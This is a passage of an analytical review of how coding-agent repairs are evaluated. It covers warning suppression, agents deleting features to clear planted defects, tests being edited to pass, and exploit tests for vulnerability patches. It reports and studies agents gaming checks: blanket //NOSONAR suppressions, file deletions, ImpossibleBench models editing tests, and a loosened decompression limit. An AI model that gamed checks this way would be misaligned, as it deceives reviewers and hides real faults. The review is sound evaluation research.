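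The re-scan pairs old and new warnings by tracking how lines move. In the repair of the public field `_number` shown in the paper, the agent deletes line 82 and inserts one line at line 16 and four at line 104. A warning on line 110 of the old file therefore corresponds to one on line 114 of the new file (110 + 1 − 1 + 4). A warning in the new file with no counterpart in the old one counts as new, even if the agent only moved the faulty line.

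Joos and colleagues also ran the agent with fewer than all three checks, then applied all three to the patches it had accepted. The second column below is the sum of the last two columns.

| Checks during the run | Patches accepted | Pass all three checks | Fail at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, re-scan and tests | 968 | 968 | 0 |
| Build and re-scan | 970 | 961 | 9 |
| Build only | 984 | 861 | 123 |
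| None | 1,000 | 751 | 249 |

The agent appears to do better when its patches face weaker checks. Counting accepted patches would give the version with no checks a 100% success rate, although a quarter of its patches were faulty. Once the build and re-scan were in place, the tests caught surprisingly little, either because few of the patches broke anything or because the projects' tests seldom exercised the changed lines.

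### How Joos and colleagues chose the warnings

Joos and colleagues started from the 161 projects in the original Sorald study. They dropped four that they had used while developing the agent and 25 that did not build or had failing tests. The 95,083 warnings in the remaining 132 projects came from 291 of the 479 rules in SonarQube's default set. Joos and colleagues randomly drew one warning for each of the 291 rules and 709 more from the remaining warnings. These 1,000 warnings come from 106 projects.

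The sampling covers many rules but gives rare ones extra weight. Bugs make up 9.2% of the sample but 3.0% of all the warnings, and vulnerabilities make up 1.2% of the sample but 0.1% of all the warnings. A random draw of 709 warnings would contain about one vulnerability, so most of the 12 in the sample must be there because each rule was guaranteed a place. The overall success rate therefore doesn't estimate the rate for a typical warning in these projects or for a typical rule.

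### Why a suppression passes almost automatically

CodeCureAgent produced plausible fixes for 968 of the 1,000 warnings (96.8%). It classified 696 warnings as real and found a plausible fix for 665 of them (95.6%). It classified the other 304 as false positives and suppressed 303 (99.7%). Nearly a third of the plausible fixes were therefore suppressions rather than changes to the program's code.

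A suppression comment does not affect what a program does, so the project still builds and its tests give the same results. It also makes SonarQube ignore the line it is on, so the target warning disappears. The three checks therefore can't detect when a comment suppresses a warning about a real fault, though they can detect a comment in the wrong place.

An agent that added `//NOSONAR` to every flagged line would therefore probably have a plausible-fix rate close to 100%, higher than CodeCureAgent's. Line similarity has the same weakness, since a model that returns every file unchanged scores well on it. According to the manual labels discussed below, suppression would have been correct for only 86 of 291 warnings (30%).

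The result also depends on which rules are active. SonarSource has a Java rule that raises a warning for each use of `NOSONAR`, since people can use the marker to hide real flaws. An administrator has to activate the rule, according to a post in *Disable NOSONAR comment*. With it on, each `//NOSONAR` comment should count as a new warning and fail the re-scan. SonarSource's *Tracking in-line suppression comments* lists a separate rule for `@SuppressWarnings`. An evaluator could turn on both rules to count suppressions without treating them as faults.

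SonarSource's *Java* page recommends marking a single unwanted warning as accepted or as a false positive in SonarQube's interface, which leaves the code unchanged.

Comments that suppress warnings can stay in the code after they are no longer needed. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 7,357 suppressions in 46 open-source Python projects, so suppressing warnings is a normal part of development. But in the ten projects they studied in detail, 50.8% of the suppressions no longer affected any warning. For instance, a developer might suppress a warning about a badly named class, later rename the class, and leave the comment behind.

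Some suppressions also hide later problems. Hu and colleagues traced the history of 1,537 suppressions and found 59 that had probably hidden at least 184 later warnings by accident. The comments in those projects name the rule they silence, whereas `//NOSONAR` silences every rule on its line. If an agent adds `//NOSONAR` to the line of an unused field and a developer later writes a password into that line, SonarQube will not report the password.

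### Precision and recall for "needs fixing"

One author inspected the agent's work on the 291 warnings drawn one per rule. The published results have a row of 191 warnings labelled "True Positive" and a row of 100 labelled "False Positive". These labels must be the agent's rather than the inspector's, because the paper reports that the agent misclassified 24 warnings, "19 wrongly classified as FP", and the false-positive row contains exactly 19 errors.

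| | Needed fixing | Did not need fixing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent judged it real | 186 | 5 | 191 |
| Agent judged it false | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Total | 205 | 86 | 291 |

Taking "needs fixing" as the positive class gives:

- precision = 186/191 = 97.4%
- recall = 186/205 = 90.7%
- F1 = 372/396 = 93.9%

Mistaking the rows for the inspector's labels would swap precision and recall but leave F1 unchanged, so checking F1 would not catch the mistake. Simply treating every warning as real gives a precision of 70.4%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 82.7%. The agent's judgement is clearly useful, but an F1 in the nineties is less impressive compared with that baseline.

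Better classification seems possible. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) ran several reasoning models more than once on each warning and compared the verdicts, achieving recall of at least 98% and specificity (the share of false warnings correctly dismissed) of at least 94.8% on three test suites. CodeCureAgent's specificity is 81/86, or 94.2%, so it falls short mainly on recall. But Klieber and colleagues asked whether a reported bug was real, which is a narrower question than whether a developer meant to break a style rule. At Tencent, Du and colleagues found that combining language models with static analysis eliminated 94% to 98% of false positives while keeping recall high.

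Joos and colleagues traced 11 of the 24 errors to the model not using evidence it had already collected. Another 11 came from missing context, in nine cases because the rule's documentation was poor or imprecise. A stronger model might avoid errors of the first kind, but it would still lack the information missing from a rule's documentation.

CodeCureAgent wrongly suppressed 19 real warnings and treated five false ones as real. Joos and colleagues consider wrongful suppression the safer error because it does not change how the program behaves. That is reasonable for a code smell, but suppressing a warning about a real vulnerability leaves the vulnerability in place and hides it from future scans. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a comparison of three agent frameworks, likewise warns that aggressive filtering can suppress real vulnerabilities.

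*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) argues that language models should not decide whether to drop a warning. In its method, a model builds a small test setting around the suspicious code, and a second, more rigorous analyser examines it. The tool drops the warning only if the analyser rules out the error and a separate check finds no flaw in the setting. This method suits errors with a precise definition, but it would be hard to apply to most code smells because no analyser can prove, for example, that a developer swapped two arguments on purpose.

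### From 96.8% plausible to 86.3% correct

The agent classified 267 of the 291 warnings correctly (91.8%). It also produced a plausible fix for 259 of these (89.0% of the 291), and the inspector accepted 251 of those fixes (86.3% of the 291).

Subtracting CodeCureAgent's 86.3% correct-fix rate from its 96.8% plausible-fix rate does not give the share of warnings whose fix passed the checks but was wrong. The 86.3% gives every rule equal weight, while the 96.8% also includes the 709 random warnings, in which common rules dominate. The definitions of a plausible fix also differ. In the manual sample, Joos and colleagues left out every misclassified warning, even if its patch had passed all three checks.

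The published counts allow a comparison within the 291 warnings. Only one of the 304 warnings that the agent judged false lacked a plausible fix, so at least 18 of the 19 mistaken suppressions must have counted as plausible. Up to five changes to code that needed none may have counted too. Adding these to the 259 gives between 277 and 283 plausible fixes, or 95% to 97%. Between 26 and 32 of them were wrong, which is 9% to 11% of the 291 warnings. The simple subtraction also gives a figure in this range. The sample has one warning per rule, so the share among everyday warnings could be higher or lower. Most of the wrong fixes were suppressions of real warnings, and eight were faulty repairs of warnings that the agent had correctly judged to be real.

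The 251 correct fixes include 81 suppressions. Of the 205 warnings that needed a code change, the agent repaired 170 correctly, or 83%. This patch-level recall, which Joos and colleagues do not report, best measures how well the agent repairs real faults. The patch-level precision of the code changes is between 93% and 96%, depending on how many of the five needless changes passed.

All of these results depend on the judgement of one inspector, who read the agent's reasoning while deciding whether a classification was right. The inspector may have accepted some classifications because the agent argued for them fluently, and might have judged them differently without reading that reasoning.

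### CORE, iSMELL and Sorald under the same checks

Joos and colleagues ran three other tools, CORE, iSMELL and Sorald, on the same 1,000 warnings and applied the same three checks to their patches. They replaced the models in CORE with GPT-4.1 mini. iSMELL, which Wu, Mu and colleagues built in 2024 to repair three kinds of code smell, first selects an analyser and then asks a model to restructure the code. Joos and colleagues used only the second step and replaced its fixed prompts with each rule's documentation, adding a worked example written by a model if the documentation had none. They ran Sorald with its 30 templates.

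The last column below follows from the other published figures.

| Tool | Plausible fixes, all 1,000 | Of the 696 judged real | Of the 304 judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeCureAgent | 968 (96.8%) | 665 (95.6%) | 303 (99.7%) |
| CORE | 676 (67.6%) | 526 (75.6%) | 150 (49%) |
| iSMELL | 628 (62.8%) | 469 (67.4%) | 159 (52%) |
| Sorald | 43 (4.3%) | 32 (4.6%) | 11 (4%) |

CodeCureAgent leads CORE by 292 warnings, and more than half of that lead (153) comes from the 304 warnings that CodeCureAgent suppressed. For those, it only had to add a comment, while CORE tried to change the code. On the warnings that CodeCureAgent judged real, its lead is 20 percentage points, compared with 29 overall.

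CORE's 150 plausible fixes in the last column are hard to interpret. Some must be needless but harmless edits, and others may be proper repairs of real warnings that CodeCureAgent suppressed by mistake.

CodeCureAgent's lead on the warnings judged real comes at least partly from feedback. Unlike the other tools, it saw build errors and failed tests and could try again. Joos and colleagues point out that even without any checks, their agent produced 751 plausible fixes to CORE's 676, although CORE could offer up to ten candidates per warning and needed only one to pass. But the 751 include suppressions. If about 303 suppressions passed in that run too, only about 448 of the 696 code changes did, or 64%, which is lower than CORE's 75.6%. Joos and colleagues do not report this split, so the 64% is only an estimate. It suggests that the agent's advantage in repairing code depends on testing and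 correcting its own patches.

Sorald's success rate is 4.3% mostly because it has templates for the rules behind only 62 of the 1,000 warnings. It proposed patches for 55 of these, and 43 passed, which is 69.4% of the warnings it covers and 78% of those it attempted. On the same 62 warnings, CodeCureAgent produced plausible fixes for all 62, iSMELL for 48 and CORE for 47.

The inspector had checked 21 of the 62 warnings by hand. Of these 21, Sorald correctly fixed 16, CORE 14, iSMELL 13 and CodeCureAgent 20. With so few warnings, a difference of two or three means little, but the counts give no evidence that the older language-model tools write better patches than a template where one exists. Six of the 62 warnings were false positives for which following the rule would have broken the code, and none of the three baselines checks for these.

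CodeCureAgent took 4.4 minutes and cost 2.9 cents per warning on average. CORE took 2.3 minutes but cost about 4 cents, because it returns long stretches of code several times. The 32 warnings that CodeCureAgent failed to fix cost 21 cents each and together made up almost a quarter of the total bill. Stopping attempts earlier would save money but lose some late successes.

### Success by size of change

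| Size of the change | Warnings | Plausible fixes |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 520 | 99.4% |
| Several lines in one file | 444 | 95.5% |
| Several files | 36 | 75.0% |

More than half of the 520 one-line changes (about 289) are suppressions, but the suppressions do not explain the high pass rate. Only three one-line changes failed, so even if all three altered code, 228 of the 231 changes that altered code passed.

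The agent struggled with changes across several files, failing in nine of 36. Patch size is an imperfect measure of difficulty, however, because it reflects what the agent tried, and an agent that misunderstands a simple warning may edit three files.

CORE and iSMELL can edit only one file, which Joos and colleagues give as one reason why these tools scored lower. This can account for only a small part of the gap, since only 27 of CodeCureAgent's plausible fixes spanned several files. CodeCureAgent cannot create, rename or delete files. Joos and colleagues count this as a weakness, but it also prevents CodeCureAgent from clearing a defect by deleting the file that contains it, as agents did in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026).

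### When the agent may edit the tests

CodeCureAgent may change a failing test if it decides that the test's expected result is wrong. One SonarQube rule requires `%n` instead of `\n` in Java format strings, so that the program uses the right line break for each operating system. After the agent made this change in one project, a test that simulates Windows failed because it split the output only at `\n`. The agent corrected the test, and the inspector had good reason to accept the correction.

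Other repairs require such edits. The repair of `_number` renames the field and makes it private, so a test that reads the old field has to change. But if an agent can rewrite the tests, passing them is weaker evidence that the program still works.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models misuse this freedom. They altered tests to contradict the written task, so that a model could pass only by cheating, and told the models not to modify the tests. GPT-5 cheated in various ways and passed 76% of one set of these tasks. The Claude models they tested cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-4.1 rarely cheated, which is weak evidence that the smaller model from the same family used in CodeCureAgent rarely does either, but a team that substitutes another model cannot rely on that.

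Based on the table of sizes, at most 27 of the 968 plausible fixes can have involved editing a test as well as the file with the warning, because such a fix changes more than one file. This limit does not cover any warnings that were in test files to begin with.

An evaluator can restore the original tests before scoring, as Zhong and colleagues did in one of their settings and as the benchmark SWE-bench Verified does. In the patches Goel and colleagues studied, 9,617 of the agents' 11,640 edits to tests were in files that the benchmark resets. For static-analysis repairs, however, the correct repairs of both `_number` and the line breaks would fail the restored tests.

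A better approach is to run both the original and the edited tests and have a person read any patch that passes only the edited ones. Flagging every patch that changes a test would leave too many to read. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), coding agents changed a test file in 472 of 1,259 performance fixes (37%). Over half of the 472 only added test cases, and three only removed some.

Even unedited tests can lead the agent to a worse repair. In OpenTripPlanner, a trip-planning program, SonarQube warned that the code unpacked archives without a size limit, so a small malicious file could expand until it exhausted the computer's resources. The agent added limits on the size and compression ratio. Two tests then failed because their archives exceeded the permitted ratio, so the agent raised that limit until they passed. The patch met all three conditions for a plausible fix, none of which required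 the agent to try a malicious archive.

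## Repaired or deleted: coding agents on 25 pull requests with planted defects

Most coding agents, unlike CodeCureAgent, can delete files. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (November 2026), Laura Wynter measured how often they delete files to get rid of a defect. Wynter is affiliated with Singapore Management University and with CodeAssure Labs, whose commercial checker, CodeAssure, is the product being tested.

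The study used 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to a copy of one of ten open-source projects. Five were correct and served as controls. The other 25 contained 31 planted defects. Most broke a rule specific to one project, such as a ban on printing to the console in service code or a requirement that every new command come with a test. Ordinary analysers don't contain such rules, and nine free tools, including SonarQube's community edition, together detected only 8 of the 31 defects.

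Three Anthropic models worked on the pull requests through the coding agent Claude Code: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, from smallest to largest. A successor to Fable 5.1 is already out, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

In one workflow, the agent worked alone and was told to review the pull request against the project's conventions and structure and to fix any problems the pull request introduced. In the other, the agent had to fix the warnings that CodeAssure reported, which the paper calls findings. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. If findings remained after the first attempt, the agent could make a second. In each workflow, each model tried each pull request five times, making 125 runs on the defective pull requests and 25 on the correct ones.

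### Three outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose a project forbids its storage code from importing its web code, and a pull request adds this file:

```python
# storage/report.py (new file)
from web.routes import make_url        # forbidden import

def report_link(report_id):
    return make_url("report", report_id)
```

An agent could repair this by moving `make_url` to a shared module that both parts of the program may use. It could also delete `report.py`. Either change removes the forbidden import, but deleting the file also removes the feature the pull request was meant to add.

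Wynter therefore sorted the runs into three outcomes:

- Repaired: no planted defect remains, and every file that the pull request added, apart from tests, still exists and contains code.
- Feature removed: no planted defect remains, but at least one of those files is missing or empty. For two pull requests that renamed something, undoing the rename also counts.
- Not repaired: at least one planted defect remains.

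Three rates follow from these:

- defect-gone rate = (repaired + feature removed) / all runs
- repair rate = repaired / all runs
- build-checked repair rate = repaired runs that also compile and keep their feature / all runs

When Fable 5.1 worked alone, it repaired the defect in 56 of the 125 runs (45%), removed the feature in 44 and left the defect in place in 25. All 56 repairs passed the build check, so the build-checked repair rate was also 45%. An evaluator who checked only whether the defect was gone would have counted 100 runs (80%) as successes, including the 44 in which the feature was deleted.

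The choice of rate can also change which model looks better. Sonnet 5.5, working alone, repaired the defect in 59 runs and removed the feature in 31. Fable has the higher defect-gone rate (80% to 72%), but Sonnet has a slightly higher repair rate (47% to 45%).

More than half of Fable's deletions (24 of 44) came from the nine pull requests that broke an architecture rule, such as the one against forbidden imports. These defects were usually in new files, and deleting a new file technically fixes a problem that the pull request introduced.

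Judging by files can misclassify a run in either direction. If an agent moves the new code into an existing file and deletes the leftover one, the run can count as a removal although the program has lost nothing. If an agent removes a feature but keeps the file, the run can count as a repair. In two Python pull requests, the planted defect was a forbidden import in code that defines a data format, and agents satisfied the rule by deleting the new code that validated the data. The scoring script counted 21 such runs as repaired because the file survived, and only the later inspection for the build check caught them.

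### Deletion in older repair tools

Patches that merely delete code misled evaluators long before language models could repair code. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg, a repair tool reported to have fixed 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of the 55, none of its patches produced the right output on the tests used to validate them. Some of those tests had checked only that the program ended without an error code. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, and some of these removed security checks or useful features.

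Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two. A delete-only tool is therefore a useful baseline, as is a model that returns every file unchanged.

Deletion is sometimes the right repair, though. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) describes a bug in PHP for which Kali disabled an `if` statement that the developers had also removed. Fixing a warning about commented-out code likewise requires only deletion.

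Current models can also delete too little. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on 34 repository tasks whose official fix removes a substantial piece of code. The models passed the original tests in 86 of 136 attempts, but 29 of those 86 patches still contained the code that the developers had removed. In many other passing patches, the model kept the old code and added a condition to bypass it. Keeping the code may be valid in some of these cases, so the developers' deletion is a reference and not the only possible answer.

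Counting every deletion as a failure would therefore be as misleading as ignoring deletions. Wynter recorded the removal of whole new files as a separate outcome, which leaves an agent free to delete individual lines.

### Results with the checker's findings

The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, for each model and workflow. The rows marked "deletion check off" come from another experiment, in which CodeAssure no longer alerted the agent that it had removed a file added by the pull request.

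| Model | Workflow | Repaired | Feature removed | Not repaired | Defect gone | Repaired, build-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Alone | 35 | 13 | 77 | 38% | 26% |
| Haiku 4.5 | With findings | 107 | 7 | 11 | 91% | 69% |
| Haiku 4.5 | With findings, deletion check off | 89 | 19 | 17 | 86% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Alone | 59 | 31 | 35 | 72% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | With findings | 118 | 2 | 5 | 96% | 90% |
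| Sonnet 5.5 | With findings, deletion check off | 92 | 29 | 4 | 97% | 70% |
| Fable 5.1 | Alone | 56 | 44 | 25 | 80% | 45% |
| Fable 5.1 | With findings | 125 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 93% |
| Fable 5.1 | With findings, deletion check off | 108 | 17 | 0 | 100% | 85% |

The findings raised every model's build-checked rate by 43 to 48 percentage points. The build check had the largest effect on Haiku with findings, lowering its rate from 86% to 69%.

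Most of the gain came from rules that an agent could not easily infer from the code. Without the checker's findings, Fable repaired the defect in 14 of 15 runs where it was visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. When the defect broke an architecture rule, Fable succeeded in 13 of 45 runs without the findings and in all 45 with them, so much of the checker's help came from telling the agent the rule. Comments from GitHub's Copilot code review, which Wynter ran without project-specific instructions, left Sonnet's build-checked rate at 46%.

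Sonnet, given the checker's findings, produced a repair in twice as many runs as Fable did without them, at a mean cost of $0.17 per run compared with $0.91 for Fable. These costs include the checker's usage but not its licence.

Findings can also make an agent do worse. One pull request made a parameter required and left four calls without it, but CodeAssure reported only one. In four of five runs with findings, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. A CodeAssure re-scan would have found nothing, so these runs would have passed as successes although three calls still lacked the parameter. Without the findings, Haiku got all four calls working in every run.

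### What the deletion check contributed

Turning the deletion check off raised the number of deletions from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. Sonnet deleted code almost as often when it had the other findings (29 runs) as when it worked alone (31 runs), so telling an agent which rule it has broken does not reliably stop it from deleting the code.

The defect-gone rate shows almost none of this effect. For Sonnet, it was 96% with the check and 97% without, while the build-checked repair rate was 90% with the check and 70% without. An evaluator who used only the defect-gone rate would have concluded that the check was useless and might have removed it, since it made runs 13% to 42% more expensive.

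The check prevented 17 removals by Fable, but nine of its repairs with the check on did not compile. Fable's build-checked rate therefore rose by only eight points, from 85% to 93%.

### What the correct pull requests measure

To count an agent's needless edits on a defective pull request, an evaluator must separate them from the necessary ones, which requires a known fix or a test of each edit, as in the studies of over-editing. An evaluator can skip this step on a correct pull request, because every code edit there is needless.

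| Model, working alone | Left the code alone | Edited it needlessly | Removed the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 25 | 16 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 of 25 | 20 | 5 |

Changes to tests and comments don't count as edits here. CodeAssure reported nothing to fix on these pull requests, and the agents made no edits in any of the 75 runs with it.

A test set needs correct programs as controls because a change that improves results on faulty code can worsen them on correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether short Python programs met their requirements. Asking it to explain its verdicts cut the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

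The results also depend on the share of pull requests that are defective, which was five-sixths in Wynter's study and is probably lower in everyday work. If 10 of 100 pull requests broke a rule and Fable's rates stayed the same, Fable alone would repair four or five of the ten. It would also make needless changes to all 90 correct ones and remove the feature from about 18 of them. This is a rough illustration, because the study included only five correct pull requests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) gives a similar calculation for models that review short functions. With one of its prompts, about 35% of rejections would be of correct code if 10% of the functions were faulty, but only 12% if 30% were.

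Controls with correct code are not enough alone, because an agent that never edits anything passes all of them. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. This rose to 88.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if the bug was absent. But on code with a failed or partial fix, the same instruction increased how often it wrongly did nothing from 77.3% to 93.6% of cases.

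### Why 125 runs are not 125 independent results

Five runs on the same pull request are not independent, because they share its difficulty. If an agent always repairs 11 of 25 pull requests and never repairs the other 14, running it five times on each gives 55 successes in 125 runs. The four extra runs per pull request give no information about how the agent would perform on other pull requests, so the effective sample size is still 25.

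Wynter reports two 95% intervals for each build-checked rate. The Wilson interval uses a standard formula for percentages and treats all 125 runs as independent. The other interval uses a cluster bootstrap, which draws 25 pull requests at random from the original 25, with repeats allowed, and calculates the repair rate from all five runs of each one drawn. The bootstrap does this 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

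For Fable alone, the rate is 45%, with a Wilson interval of 36% to 54% and a bootstrap interval of 28% to 62%. The bootstrap interval is nearly twice as wide, and interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent results, so the 125 runs carry only about as much information as 30 to 35 independent ones. Most pull requests must have produced nearly the same result each time.

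Other studies show similar gaps. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which also repeated each task five times, found that bootstrap intervals over tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as Wilson intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that grouping related questions could make the standard error, which determines an interval's width, more than three times as large.

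Resampling also has a weakness with so few pull requests. Fable with findings repaired all 125 runs before the build check, so every resample gives 100% and the interval shrinks to a single point. This understates the uncertainty, because even if Fable failed on 11% of all similar pull requests, a random sample of 25 would contain no failures about once in 20 times. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally that standard intervals, including the versions for grouped questions, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points.

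### Paired tests

Overlapping intervals do not show whether one workflow is better, because both workflows were tested on the same pull requests, some easy and some hard. A paired test removes the effect of this shared difficulty by comparing the workflows on each pull request. Miller recommends paired comparisons because models tend to find the same questions hard, so pairing results by question estimates the difference more precisely than treating the two scores as unrelated.

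Wynter averaged the five runs for each pull request and subtracted one workflow's average from the other's. If the workflows were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore recalculates the mean difference for every combination of plus and minus signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations in which it is at least as large as the observed one. For the gain from findings, the p-value was below 0.001 for all three models.

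Before the build check, Fable made 17 fewer repairs with the deletion check off, a drop of 14 points. This is weak evidence (p = 0.12) because all 17 lost repairs came from exactly four pull requests. The p-value implies this number. Fable had a perfect score with the deletion check on, so every pull request that differed did worse with it off. The signs of four differences have 16 possible combinations, and two are as extreme as this result (2/16 = 0.125).

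Treating runs as independent can make a difference appear statistically significant. The defect was gone 91% of the time for Haiku with findings and 80% of the time for Fable alone. A test that matches individual runs gives a p-value of 0.029, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test over pull requests gives 0.27.

### How far the results can be trusted

Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, and both main results, that findings help and that agents need a check for deletions, favour the product. Wynter took some precautions. The defects and their scoring rules existed before any run, the scoring script does not use the checker, and the outcome of every run is public. But the same team built the script and the checker. It also added the rules on emptied files and reverted renames after looking at scored results, which moved nine runs from "repaired" to "feature removed".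 Nobody audited the final changes without knowing which workflow had produced them. Outsiders can recompute the statistics, but they need a confidentiality agreement to see and rescore the agents' changes.

CodeAssure also had the advantage of being configured with each project's rules, including the types of rules that the planted defects broke, and it detected at least part of each of the 31 defects. It might not have this advantage elsewhere, because real projects often have incomplete rules or no written ones.

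Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed hardware designs and missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had made while writing the designs, but only 9 of 504 bugs planted in the same designs. Many of the defects planted in the 25 pull requests were also in small new files that little else depended on, so the files were easy to delete. An agent working on a warning in a long-established file would probably break the build by deleting the file, so Fable's 35% removal rate should not be applied to such warnings.

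The agents could not compile code or run tests, which is unusual for coding agents. Of the 851 repairs that Wynter checked across all workflows, 50 did not compile, all in Rust and C++. Agents with a compiler might have corrected many of these. A compiler would also have helped the agents that worked alone find defects, because a standard Rust build with its usual code checks detected six of the ten defects in Rust projects. The gap between the two workflows might therefore be smaller in ordinary use. The build-checked rate does not show whether the repaired code behaves correctly, since nobody ran the projects' tests.

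The two workflows also differed in more than the findings, because one agent had to review a whole change while the other had a list to work through and could make a second attempt. This matters most for the correct pull requests, where the second agent had an empty list and no reason to edit. Gloaguen and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate of leaving correct code alone from 36.5% to 88.5% by changing only the prompt. The difference between the first agent's constant edits and the second's lack of any could therefore come largely from the instructions. To separate the two causes, an evaluator would have to give both agents the same review instruction and only one of them the findings. The experiment with the deletion check is sounder in this respect, because both versions had the same instructions and the same limit on attempts.

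## Vulnerability repairs tested with exploits and not only with a scanner

A re-scan shows whether code still matches an analyser's rules, but not whether an attack still works. Abtahi and Azim measured their 100% success rate on vulnerabilities with a re-scan, so it is weak evidence of security. Some evaluators also attack the revised program.

### A patch that clears the warning and leaves the flaw open

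The Apache Cassandra database once had a vulnerability in its remote management. Anyone who connected could send a Java object of any class in place of a username and password, and when Java rebuilds certain objects from network data, an attacker can use them to run code. *PredicateFix* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints part of CodeQL's rule against this. The rule warns unless the program sets a configuration key that restricts the accepted classes. It checks the key's name but not its value, which is reasonable for finding faults, since a program that sets the key is usually safe.

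A model can satisfy such a rule with a useless value. Suppose that it adds the first of these two settings:

```java
// warning gone, flaw open: "*" accepts objects of every class
env.put("jmx.remote.rmi.server.credentials.filter.pattern", "*");

// repaired: accepts text and nothing else
env.put("jmx.remote.rmi.server.credentials.filter.pattern",
        "java.lang.String;!*");
```

Unlike a re-scan, a test can distinguish the two by connecting with an object of some other class and checking that the program rejects it.

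Even the second setting was wrong for Cassandra, because it needs Java 10 and Cassandra also had to run on Java 8. GPT-4o proposed the setting when given CodeQL's documentation for the rule, which recommends it.

Developers also silence warnings by accident. Xiao and colleagues collected developers' security fixes that had removed a CodeQL warning. They kept 117 and discarded 13 in which an unrelated change had removed the warning, such as a switch to a library that the rule does not cover.

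### What an exploit test can and cannot show

A proof-of-vulnerability test is a small program that carries out a known attack. It fails on the vulnerable code and passes on the repaired code. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) describes a Java method that builds a web address, where an attacker could insert `..` to reach restricted directories. The official repair checks the finished address for `..`. An altered version checks the name of a placeholder instead, so the code still appears to guard against the attack, but the test fails.

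Garg and Degiovanni counted a patch as successful if it compiled and passed the exploit tests, so a patch could have passed by removing the vulnerable feature. To catch such patches, many evaluators also run the project's ordinary tests.

A bad repair can block the exploit and pass the project's existing tests. In PHP, the call `range(9.9, '0')` crashed because of a faulty check on its argument types. A repair tool added code that stops with an error message when either argument is not text. The repair prevented the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But the call is legitimate, and the test that PHP's developers wrote for their own repair requires it to return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9.

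In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran three repair systems based on language models on 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects. They also collected the tests that developers had added when fixing these vulnerabilities. Over 40% of the patches that stopped the exploit and passed the old tests failed the developers' new ones. Some of the failing patches may still be acceptable repairs, because a new test can be specific to one solution.

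*cve bench* is a 2026 benchmark of 20 recent vulnerabilities in Python projects. Many official fixes came without tests, so Claude Sonnet wrote the missing tests from the security advisory, the original code and the fix. Each test had to fail before the fix and pass after it. According to a correction in the benchmark's write-up, *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), five of the tests still rejected valid alternative repairs. Correcting those tests raised the models' success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points.

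### 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities

In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) asked a Gemini model for five patches for each of 64 vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a collection of real Java vulnerabilities with exploit tests. One attempt timed out, leaving 319 patches. The paper calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in the introduction but Gemini 3.0 Flash in the description of the experiment. Both are older models, and the prompt was minimal.

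Each patch had to compile, pass the exploit test and pass the project's test suite.

| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed everything | 79 | 24.8% |
| Failed the exploit test and the test suite | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Failed only the exploit test | 33 | 10.3% |
| Failed only the test suite | 1 | 0.3% |

The 33 patches that failed only the exploit test are the most dangerous, because a team that relies on ordinary tests would accept them with the vulnerability still in place.

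The patches in the largest group probably did less damage than its label suggests, because an insecure patch had to fail only one functional test to be placed there. The published averages imply that nine of the 164 patches passed no tests and the other 155 passed about 98% of them on average.

Overlap between the tests may explain this. Vul4J uses exploit tests from the projects' own suites where they exist. If Al-Maamari left these in the suite, a patch that did not fix the vulnerability would also fail the suite, even if it broke nothing. That would fit the counts, since 164 of the 197 compiled patches that failed the exploit test also failed the suite, compared with 1 of the 80 that passed the exploit test. Al-Maamari does not say whether the two sets of tests were separate, so the finding that half of the patches broke the program is uncertain. This uncertainty does not affect the finding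 that only a quarter stopped the exploit.

### What partial credit adds and obscures

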